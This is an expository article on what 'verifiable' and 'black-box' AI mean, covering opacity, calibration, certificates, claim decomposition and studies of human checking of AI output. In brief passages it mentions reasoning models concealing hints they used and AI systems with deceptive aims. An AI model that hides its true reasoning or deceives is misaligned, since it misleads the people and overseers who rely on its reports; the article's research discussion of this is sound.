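# Verifiable AI and black-box AI: what the terms mean and how to make an AI system's output checkable by a human

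## What verifiable, transparent and black box mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort loan applications, read medical scans and answer questions, and the people who receive their outputs have to decide whether to rely on them. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings they cannot inspect or follow. A system is transparent to a person who has access to its workings or to the relevant facts about them. An output is verifiable when a given person can use the evidence supplied to establish, with acceptable effort, whether it is correct. Writers on AI often treat transparency, a property of systems, and verifiability, a property of outputs, as the same thing, which causes much of the confusion about "verifiable AI".

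A black-box tool can produce output that a person can check, as two tools that teachers use on student essays show. Plagiarism software marks passages in the essay and shows the published text that each one matches. A teacher who knows nothing about how the software searches can still read the two passages side by side and see whether they agree. An AI-writing detector is also a black box to her, but if it returns only a percentage, such as 87% likely to be machine-written, she has nothing to check it against and can only decide whether to believe it.

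The teacher is the checker here, meaning the person or program that decides whether to accept a claim. A claim is the exact statement that the checker must find true or false, and a small change of wording can make a checkable claim uncheckable. The report lets her settle the claim "These four sentences also appear in that article." It does not settle "The student cheated," since the student may have forgotten a quotation mark, or both texts may draw on an older one. "The rest of the essay is original" is even harder to check. No report can display the absence of a match, so she has to trust the software on that point.

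Evidence is material that comes with an output and bears on whether that particular claim is true. It counts as a certificate, or witness, if a simple, fixed procedure can confirm it and so settle the claim. Two matching passages are a certificate for the claim that they match, because anyone can compare them letter by letter. The detector's percentage is a bare score, a number or label that comes with nothing a person could use to test it in the single case. A bare score can still be calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. If a calibrated detector gives 87% to a thousand essays, about 870 of them will turn out to be machine-written, but a teacher with one of those essays still cannot tell whether it belongs to the 870 or to the other 130.

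A checker can make two kinds of error: false acceptance, which is accepting a false claim, and false rejection, which is rejecting a true one. A checking procedure has soundness if it limits false acceptance whatever the system outputs, even if the system is badly wrong or its maker is dishonest. It has completeness if true claims can pass. A teacher who dismisses every accusation of copying never accepts a false one, but also never catches a student who copied. Human checkers are also prone to overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Providing evidence doesn't reduce overreliance if nobody reads it. Most workplaces aim for complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

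### Definitions of transparency and opacity

For years researchers asked for "interpretable" models without explaining what they wanted, and Lipton (2016) responded with a set of definitions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He treats transparency as the opposite of being a black box and looks for it at three levels, which are the entire model, its parts and its training procedure. The entire model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, might represent all patients whose diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure.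 Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will arrive at a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

Lipton used these distinctions to argue against calling whole families of models readable. A very long rule list or a very deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. The weights of a linear model look intuitive but can mislead. Vaccination, for example, may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. His terms are still used, though not always with his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes algorithmic transparency as a fully open mathematical process from input to output, whereas Lipton used the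 term to describe training.

Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly. A common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that most influenced its classification. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output, but post-hoc explanations often come with no assurance that they are faithful. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that such explanations "are often not reliable, and can be misleading". Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that the output is correct, since a model can reach a wrong diagnosis by exactly the route the explanation describes. Lipton came close to the idea of verifiability when he considered the European Union's plans for a right to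 explanation. He thought a useful explanation would have to rest on falsifiable propositions and give people a way to contest them.

Philosophers have defined the opposite of transparency, opacity, and most of them start from Paul Humphreys, who worked on computer simulation. By his 2009 definition, which *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* adopts, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a deadline, so that the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time. He observes that with large language models neither users nor engineers can do so in real time,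 and perhaps not always afterwards. A few months earlier, in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Schliesser (2026) had described this ignorance as a practical matter of weighing the quality of an output against the effort of watching the process. Physicists made that trade-off long ago when they used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from large numbers of random trials, even though some were inscrutable in practice.

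Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, finds that Humphreys's definition of opacity correctly identifies the problem behind scientists' complaints about some forms of machine learning, but is incomplete. Scientists also lack informative descriptions of a model at any level above the single calculation. An engineer with time to follow every multiplication in an image classifier might still not know which features of the image it responds to. "Opacity" can therefore be used either for all such difficulties or for one specific problem behind them. Beisbart's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), divides the topic into five questions: what aspects opacity has, where it comes from, what interpretability is good for, how to get more of it, and how much of it to expect.

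A system can be opaque for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics. In *How the machine thinks*, a study of opacity in spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms. A company or state may keep the workings secret on purpose. The person concerned may lack the technical training to follow them. Or the opacity may come from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate, so that even an expert with full access cannot understand them. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, covers all three with the phrase "inaccessible or incomprehensible". It helps to ask which of the two a vendor means, because disclosure ends secrecy but does little for complexity, and a company may blame complexity when it is keeping a secret. According to *When the black box problem becomes the default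 message*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a similar charge in a 2026 conference talk, saying that the industry's public statements seem to blur what nobody can know with what companies know and withhold.

The philosopher Will Fleisher notes that there is still little agreement on what transparency, interpretability and explainability mean, and he would base all three on the concept of understanding. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the terms. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it, including its training data, its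 design and who deployed it. This is far broader than anything in Lipton, and a developer could provide much of this transparency through good documentation, without anyone following the system's calculations. NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) had used "transparency" for whether an output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, which is much closer to verifiability. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change again.

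### Four things to check

People use "verifiable AI" for checking an AI system's answer, its reasoning, the model as a whole, or whether a particular model produced the output. A guarantee about one of these may provide no assurance about the others.

When people need to check an answer, verifiable AI means a system whose answers come in a form someone can test. In 2025, two AI systems worked on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems outside the competition and scored high enough for a gold medal. Agenda Digitale's *Perché l'intelligenza artificiale è sempre più difficile da spiegare* reports that mathematicians could confirm the proofs were correct, although how the systems found them remained largely obscure. Schliesser, commenting on remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, sees a loss in this, because the slow search for a proof also teaches mathematicians about their tools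 and how different fields connect. That is a real loss of understanding, but the theorem is as well established as before.

The reasoning is worth checking separately from the answer, because two mistakes can cancel and produce a right answer. This check depends on legibility, the ease with which a reader less capable than the author can follow and check a piece of reasoning. The text alone may be enough to establish that the written argument is valid. That the system used this argument to reach its answer is a separate claim about its workings, and there is evidence against assuming it. Reasoning models often fail to mention hints they have used, and *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites this result against treating written reasoning as showing how the model works.

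Someone checking the model as a whole asks how it behaves over many cases or how its makers built it. When engineers call such a system verifiable, they mean that it can be formally verified. They state a requirement in mathematical terms, e.g. that a controller never commands a speed above some limit, and prove that a component meets it for every input in a given range. The proof covers only that component and that requirement. In policy debates, "verifiable" more often describes developers' claims about their own work, such as that they left certain data out of training or that a model passed certain safety tests. Outsiders can audit such a claim if they get the records and access needed to confirm it. People can also check a model by its track record. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that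 a high fraction of them are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to conclude that we are justified in believing the next one. That may well be right, but the justification comes from the model's past performance and would be the same if the next prediction were inaccurate.

A provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model for the large one a customer is paying for. Cryptographic proof of execution lets the customer confirm that the stated model computed a given output from a given input. Sellers of this technique also call it verifiable AI, but the proof does not show whether the answer is true.

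### Why transparency and verifiability are independent

A system's transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for its output to be verifiable. The following table has examples of all four combinations, including verifiable output from a system that is not transparent (top left) and unverifiable output from a transparent system (bottom right).

| | The user can check the output when it arrives | The user cannot check the output when it arrives |
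|---|---|---|
| The user cannot follow the workings | A neural network that draws its path through a maze | A proprietary score for the risk of reoffending |
| The user can follow the workings | A short search program that draws its path through a maze | A formula with two inputs that forecasts reoffending |

A person can check whether the neural network's path crosses a wall without understanding the network. The formula's forecast is harder to check, even though its calculation is open. COMPAS is a proprietary tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider its scores, with cautions. According to research that Konrad and colleagues cite, COMPAS did not outperform a simple model with two features on data from Broward County. Suppose the two features are age and the number of past convictions. A judge can then recompute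 the simple model's score by hand, and the defendant can dispute the count of convictions, neither of which is possible with a secret calculation. But neither the judge nor the defendant can find out today whether the defendant will reoffend, and waiting may not settle the question. If the court detains him, the forecast is never tested, and if the forecast was a 60% risk, either outcome is compatible with it.

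The judge can verify that the formula gives this score for these inputs, but the claim that matters to the court is about the man. Beisbart and Räz discuss an idea from the philosopher Emily Sullivan that explains this gap. She holds that "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how a model relates to the thing it models, limits what we can understand from the model, rather than ignorance of how the model works inside. A program that computes factorials may be a black box to its user without harm, because the user knows what task it performs. The formula has no hidden parts, but its link to one defendant's conduct is as uncertain as that of any secret score.

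### *The Open-Box Fallacy* and Verification Coverage

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, a May 2026 position paper by Konrad and colleagues, addresses whether an organization may deploy an opaque system, and reports no experiment of its own. They accept that knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms is useful evidence, and call this the open-box principle. The fallacy is to make such knowledge the deciding condition for deployment. They argue that this knowledge is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because a fully understood system may still lack a defined domain of use, monitoring, or anyone accountable for its errors.

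Part of the argument is that AI systems do some tasks well and others badly. In a field experiment with consultants, AI improved work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. Permission should therefore cover a particular use rather than a model in general. Konrad and colleagues also draw on the way societies license experts. A surgeon may operate without anyone having a theory of how she thinks, provided she has passed examinations and practiced under supervision, is liable for her mistakes, and can lose her license. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but copies of one model are likely to all make the same mistake, unlike a group of surgeons, so catching it late does more harm.

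Konrad and colleagues sort checks into three classes. Formal verifiers, such as proof assistants and the rules of a game, are decisive within a specified formal system. Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and field monitoring, give probabilistic results. This class includes software test suites because no suite tests everything. Social-normative verifiers are institutional checks on decisions about people's rights and opportunities, such as those in credit, hiring and criminal justice. They propose a six-component profile, called Verification Coverage, for reporting how well these checks cover a given deployment.

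| Component | Question | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls inside the authorized domain? | Share of logged queries within the declared scope |
| Verifier strength | Is there a formal, empirical or institutional check on outputs? | A check for each output, and evaluators' accuracy as the model nears their own ability |
| Monitoring maturity | Does anyone detect failures and drift after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
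| Accountability clarity | Is a named actor responsible? | An accountable party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people obtain reasons and appeal? | A documented route of appeal, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Are there triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system? | Thresholds, a named decision-maker and the time to action |

For a deployment *d*, each component *vᵢ(d)* is 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The minimum rule sets VC_min(*d*) = min *vᵢ(d)*, so a deployment with any component at 0 cannot be authorized. Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average alongside the profile, but not as a replacement for it. An average can hide a missing component. With equal weights, a system that has every component except a route of appeal would average 5/6, or about 0.83, but it gets 0 under the minimum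 rule. A system that passes may be considered for deployment, but nobody is obliged to deploy it.

Konrad and colleagues grade the existing regimes for medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and all five have at least one "low". If "low" counts as absent, the rule would currently block AI in all five fields. Konrad and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves for monitoring in medicine, which is that field's "low". A review of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Konrad and colleagues describe the grades as illustrative rather than as measurements, and no one has yet shown that deployments with a full profile do less harm. The yes-or-no scoring also depends on a large judgment about what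 counts as "sufficiently documented".

Konrad and colleagues consider the objection that only internal inspection could reveal a system with deceptive aims. They concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal, but deny that this makes it a general requirement. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information in a model's internal representations and the model's output behavior. The study is evidence against relying on the inspection of large neural networks. It is only weak evidence against Rudin's proposal to use models for high-stakes decisions that are simple enough to read from the start. *The Open-Box Fallacy* barely addresses that proposal.

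The disagreement matters most in practice for doctors. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* considers an opaque but reliable system that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return, and argues that it undermines the doctor's knowledge. The argument requires that the system is opaque, that such systems can malfunction, that the stakes are high, and that the doctor cannot check whether the output is correct. Konrad and colleagues could accept this argument, since they excuse opacity only where there is some other check. A doctor cannot check a prediction of recurrence on the day of the consultation. A readable model would not change that, but she could at least see whether it had used the right facts about her patient.

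## Choosing the claim to check and judging whether it can be checked

A single paragraph from an AI system may contain a dozen claims, some true and some false, and a reader who has to accept or reject the whole paragraph will probably accept it if most of it looks right. Programs that score a response as one unit have the same weakness. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which presents a checking system called HallDetect, points out that the correct text around an invented fact hides it from such a program. The first step in checking is therefore to split the output into separate statements that are each true or false. Someone also has to decide who will check them, considering what that person knows and how much time she has.

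### Splitting an output into claims

Developers usually have a language model split the text into claims. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on AI agents that analyze data, instructs the model to break an answer into minimal standalone claims and keep the original meaning. A claim stands alone if a reader can understand it without the sentences around it, so "She stopped taking it in May" has to become "Mrs. Lee stopped taking warfarin in May." Rewriting is risky because the model may silently correct a mistake, and the checker then approves a claim that the original text never made. HallDetect avoids this by copying claims word for word, but a copied claim may not stand alone. The simplest remedy is probably to show the checker each rewritten claim next to the original sentence.

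Language models seem to extract claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, and the model had missed three. The sample is small, and the authors were grading their own tool. Missed claims matter because nobody will check them, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) judges splitting methods partly by how well they cover the source text. Examples and hypotheticals should be left out, however. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that they are not claims anyone can substantiate, so a checker who treats them as claims will mark the system down unfairly.

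Take an invented summary of a hospital stay:

> Mrs. Lee, 67, came into hospital on March 3 with pneumonia. Her creatinine rose from 80 to 140 µmol/L after she started gentamicin, which damaged her kidneys. She has no drug allergies. She has recovered well and will not return to hospital within 30 days.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, and gentamicin is an antibiotic. The checker is a hospital pharmacist who has the full record and ten minutes to check the claim.

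| Claim | Evidence | Can the pharmacist check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Lee is 67. | Date of birth in the record | Now |
| She came into hospital on March 3. | Admission record | Now |
| She had pneumonia. | X-ray report and the doctors' diagnosis | Now, if she accepts the radiologist's reading |
| Her creatinine rose from 80 to 140 µmol/L. | Laboratory results | Now |
| The rise came after her first dose of gentamicin. | Times on the drug chart and the laboratory results | Now |
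| Gentamicin damaged her kidneys. | Nothing that settles it, since the infection could also have done so | No |
| She has no drug allergies. | An empty allergy list | No, not from the record |
| She has made a good recovery. | No agreed standard | No, not as worded |
| She will not return to hospital within 30 days. | Hospital records a month from now | Later |

The drug chart is relevant to the claim about kidney damage because it confirms that Mrs. Lee took the drug, but it isn't enough to establish the cause. The instructions for judging evidence in *VeriGraph* have one mark for evidence that is about the claim and another for evidence that is sufficient to support it. A checker in a hurry can easily mistake relevant evidence for sufficient evidence.

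Rewording makes some of the other claims checkable. The pharmacist could be given "The record lists no drug allergies" and "She walks without help and no longer needs oxygen." Both are weaker than the original claims, so the pharmacist should not treat the originals as confirmed. Adding "probably" to the last claim would make it less checkable, because no single outcome could then refute it, just as no single outcome refutes a 60% risk of reoffending.

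Someone else checking the claims would sort the table differently. Mrs. Lee may remember a reaction to penicillin that isn't in her record, but she can't read an X-ray. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires a method of verification to be acceptable to its intended audience, and distinguishes a claim from the evidence for it. A patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart, and a pharmacologist can check the studies behind it.

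A list of claims taken from a summary can't show what the summary left out. If the doctors had stopped Mrs. Lee's blood thinner and the summary omitted this, all nine claims could be true and the summary could still be dangerous. The pharmacist needs to check a tenth claim, that the summary mentions every change to her medication. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. In that study, the OpenAI model GPT-5-mini split tasks into smaller questions, and people answered some of them. Several of the tasks were to judge whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. For these, the model produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about deception. Splitting raised accuracy on search questions and long reading passages, but not on the three deception datasets.

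### Finding an answer and checking it

Sorting claims in this way assumes that evidence is useful because it lets someone check the claim. Fok and Weld (2023) defend a strong form of this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*. They consider a person who receives an AI system's recommendation on a single case, perhaps with an explanation, and then makes the final decision. They argue that the explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. By improvement they mean complementary performance, in which the person and the AI system together perform better than either would alone. Their thesis doesn't cover other uses of explanations, such as debugging or auditing a model.

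Much research on explainable AI aims instead to describe faithfully how a model reached its output. Fok and Weld consider this faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argues that people often solve a problem by fast intuition and justify the answer afterwards by slower reasoning. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but it is still useful to a listener who can check it. Conversely, the complete list of weights in a large linear model is a faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to verify a prediction.

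The main example is a maze, where the AI answers whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only the answer must trust it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it quickly, accept the answer if the path crosses no walls, and save her effort for the mazes where the path fails. Together they can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

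Fok and Weld compare the maze to the NP problems of computer science, which are yes-or-no problems where a short certificate lets anyone confirm a "yes" quickly, however hard it was to find. One such problem is whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points have the same color. A network of 50 points has 3⁵⁰ possible colorings, or about 7 × 10²³, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Checking a proposed coloring *c* only requires confirming that *c(u)* ≠ *c(v)* for every pair of linked points *u* and *v*, which takes 100 comparisons if there are 100 links. Mazes are much easier to solve, since a computer can search one in time proportional to its size. The comparison holds only in that a person with a pencil takes much longer to find a path through a maze than to check one.

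If an AI says a maze can be solved, a valid path proves it right. If the path it draws runs through a wall, another path may still exist, and the person has to start searching. An AI that says the maze can't be solved needs different evidence, such as an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit. Incomplete evidence can also help. Fok and Weld argue that a drawing of 90% of the path may save the person enough effort to improve the team's results.

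A small change to the question can make the same evidence almost useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one has the shortest path from the start. The AI names one exit and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path is valid, but she learns nothing about the other two exits. Fok and Weld predict that this drawing would not lead to complementary performance, but that drawings of the shortest paths to all three exits would. They tested neither prediction, and the second seems too optimistic. She could compare the lengths of the three paths, but she couldn't see whether the AI had missed a shorter route to one of the exits.

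An explanation that highlights supporting text can help a reader check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. The reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. But suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the entire review and judge it herself to find that out, so the highlighting saves her no work.

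Defenders of such highlighting reply that it can expose a bad reason, such as a model diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes happens but expect it to be rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons, as with the film review. A model can also give a correct answer for a bad reason. The person may then reject that answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem from scratch.

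### Evidence for and against the thesis

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 entries from 25 papers. Each entry pairs a task with a type of explanation. The entries divide as follows.

| | Team beat both members | Unclear | Team did not beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not enable verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

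In the three unclear entries, the team beat both of its members. Teams that saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores did too, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

The division is perfect, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations enable verification, and they did so after the studies' results were out. Some of their decisions are debatable. In two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts, the explanations were written rationales. Fok and Weld coded the interactive rationale as enabling verification and the static one as not, which matches how the two studies turned out. Verifiability is also confounded with the type of explanation. Of the 21 failures, 17 used feature importance, which indicates how much each input influenced the prediction, and none of the five successes did. The table makes the thesis plausible, but a proper test would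 vary the evidence while keeping the task the same.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, unaided participants were right 69.3% of the time. Showing participants search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among nine forms of assistance. Participants with this evidence did better than unaided participants when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but lowered accuracy below the unaided level when the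 verdict was wrong.

These results fit the thesis. But in a later round with more practiced participants, the evidence no longer produced a significant improvement, perhaps because the participants had learned to find it themselves. Xu and colleagues also found that AI suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis. Wrong suggestions distracted people, especially on tedious tasks.

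*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether an AI's written justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Answers are sorted into four groups by whether they are right and whether a reader who sees only the answer judges it correctly. The score is the average, across the four groups, of how accurately readers judge the answers when they also see the justification. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time. In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because readers missed more of those models' wrong answers. Most of the readers were language models, which Zhu and colleagues had compared with 19 students on mathematics problems. On factual questions, rewriting the justification in a clearer style did not reliably raise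 scores. They rose consistently only when a stronger model checked the justification claim by claim and marked the doubtful claims.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the thesis as a general rule. A program computes an explanation *Z* from the features of the case *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*, so *Z* can't contain any information about the truth that *X* and *Ŷ* lack. An ideal reasoner therefore gains nothing from *Z*, so *R(X, Ŷ, Z)* = *R(X, Ŷ)*, where *R* is the best result she can expect with the information given. Explanations help real people by drawing out information that they would otherwise miss, which doesn't always involve verification. For instance, a warning that the model is unreliable reveals nothing about the right answer but may prompt a doctor to rely on what she knows about the patient. Guo and colleagues conclude that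 verifiability amounts to usefulness only where the explanation directly reveals the truth. A path through a maze does so, although their ideal reasoner wouldn't need it, since she could solve the maze herself.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews and found that highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because they also require the person and the AI together to be more accurate than the AI alone. Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, so much of the benefit can't have come from checking. If the aim is only for people to do better than they did before, the thesis is too strong. It is more convincing as an account of when a person can improve on an AI that is more accurate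 than she is.

Microsoft has already included the idea in its guidance for designers, *Verification-focused explanations*, which uses the maze and question-answering examples. But the guidance warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

### What makes a claim uncheckable

Some claims cannot be checked when they are made because they are about the future. The claim that Mrs. Lee will not return to hospital within 30 days can be checked once the 30 days have passed, if someone records what happened. Sometimes the decision prevents the check, as when a court detains a defendant and no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

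Waiting for the outcome doesn't always show whether a person was right to rely on the AI, because outcomes depend partly on chance. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which the AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays the loan and the other defaults. Nothing in the files distinguished them, so no explanation could have shown the lender which prediction to reject. Fok and Weld therefore object to judging whether reliance on AI was appropriate by how each case turned out. They would ask whether the lender followed whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's. She can answer that from past performance, but past performance doesn't verify an individual prediction.

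The remaining obstacles are the lack of an agreed standard, as with "a good recovery", and a checker who lacks the necessary knowledge. Psychologists studying groups dealt with both long before the present debate. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues investigated when a member who has the right answer can convince the others, and called such an answer demonstrable. Fok and Weld give the four conditions for this:

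1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for stating and testing answers.
2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the correct answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

A maze with a path drawn through it meets all four conditions. "A good recovery" fails the first, and the forecast about readmission fails the second. The diagnosis of pneumonia fails the third if the checker is Mrs. Lee with only the X-ray to go by. When an AI has the correct answer, its designers are responsible for meeting the fourth. A system that returns only "yes" may be right about the maze, but it hasn't shown that it is.

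Laughlin called problems with demonstrable answers intellective, and contrasted them with judgmental tasks, such as questions of taste, where a group can only aim for consensus. Groups could solve intellective problems if just one member had the correct answer. This is encouraging for work with AI, where there may be only one person and one system. But the people who receive an answer also need a reason to care whether it is correct. In *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (University of Kansas, 2022), the management researcher Nate Meikle notes that someone in a meeting may want to please the boss more than to get the right answer.

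### What a check is worth

Checkable answers can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose answers a person can check perfectly. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the AI's answer when it is correct and otherwise classifies the image herself. The team's expected accuracy is

0.1 + (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.82.

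Blake's accuracy rises from 0.5 alone to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. In general, an AI with accuracy *a* raises a person's accuracy *h* by *a*(1 − *h*), so a less accurate person gains more.

The calculation assumes that Avery is just as accurate on the images that the AI gets wrong as on the rest. The team could stay at 80% if the AI succeeds only on images that she would have classified correctly anyway, or reach 90% if it succeeds only on images that she would have missed. The calculation also ignores the effort of checking, although nine of every ten answers that Avery checks will be wrong. She might reasonably decide that two extra percentage points aren't worth that effort.

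Whether a check is worth the trouble depends on four quantities, which are the share of claims that are false, the share of false claims that the check catches, the loss from accepting a false claim, and the cost of the check. A check pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose that 5% of claims are false, a check catches 80% of those, and accepting a false claim costs $1,000. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 per claim, so a pharmacist whose time costs $60 an hour should spend no more than 40 minutes on it. Searching the record for an hour would cost more than the check is worth, but evidence that reduces the search to five minutes would cut the cost to $5. If she also wrongly rejects 10% of the true claims, at a cost of $200 each, the check's value falls by 0.95 × 0.1 × $200 = $19, leaving $21.

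The rule also helps decide which claims to check first. Suppose only 1% of statements about allergies are wrong and a check catches half of those, but each mistake costs $100,000. Checking each statement is then worth $500, far more than checking an admission date that nobody will use.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who used similar reasoning to explain why people over-rely on AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation to check the AI against the risk of following it blindly, and skip the check if the effort outweighs the risk. A larger reward for correct decisions should therefore make people check more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style* says this can explain why explanations often fail to improve decisions, but expresses doubt that it applies to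 every kind of work with AI.

The person who does the checking is often not the one who bears the loss. If the $1,000 loss falls on the hospital and the pharmacist expects to bear only $50 of it, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2 to her. She may sensibly skip a check that is worth $40 to the hospital, unless it sets aside time for her to do it.

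## What a bare score tells and what must be given with it

The pharmacist checking Mrs. Lee's discharge summary could open the patient's record, but a person who receives a bare score has no such record to check and may not even know what the number measures. Turnitin, whose software many universities run on student work, reports the percentage of the text that the software attributes to AI, so 40% doesn't mean a 40% chance that the student cheated. COMPAS, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, compares him with a sample of other people and places him on a scale from one to ten, so a 10 is closer to a rank than a probability. Software that interprets DNA mixtures reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if a stranger had.

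Suppose a detector's score is a probability, and it gives an essay an 87% chance of being machine-written. A teacher who doubts that the software computed 87% from this essay can run the software again. To find out whether essays with that score are usually machine-written, she needs results for many essays whose origin is known. To find out whether this particular essay was machine-written, she needs evidence other than the score.

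### Calibration

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, requires that for every value *p*,

P(*Y* = 1 | score = *p*) = *p*,

where *Y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. To test this, an auditor collects old cases whose truth has since come out, groups those with similar scores, and compares the average score in each group with the share of claims that were true. Suppose 600 cases have an average score of 0.9, but only 80% of the claims were true, while another 400 have an average score of 0.6 and 60% were true. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by the group's share of the cases. Here it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

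The test needs many cases. If a detector is calibrated, then out of 1,000 essays it scores at 87%, usually between about 850 and 890 will be machine-written, so a count of 700 would show that the detector is overconfident. A count of seven out of ten would show very little. A single essay can't be used for the test, even if the student later confesses, because one case can refute only a score of exactly 0 or 1.

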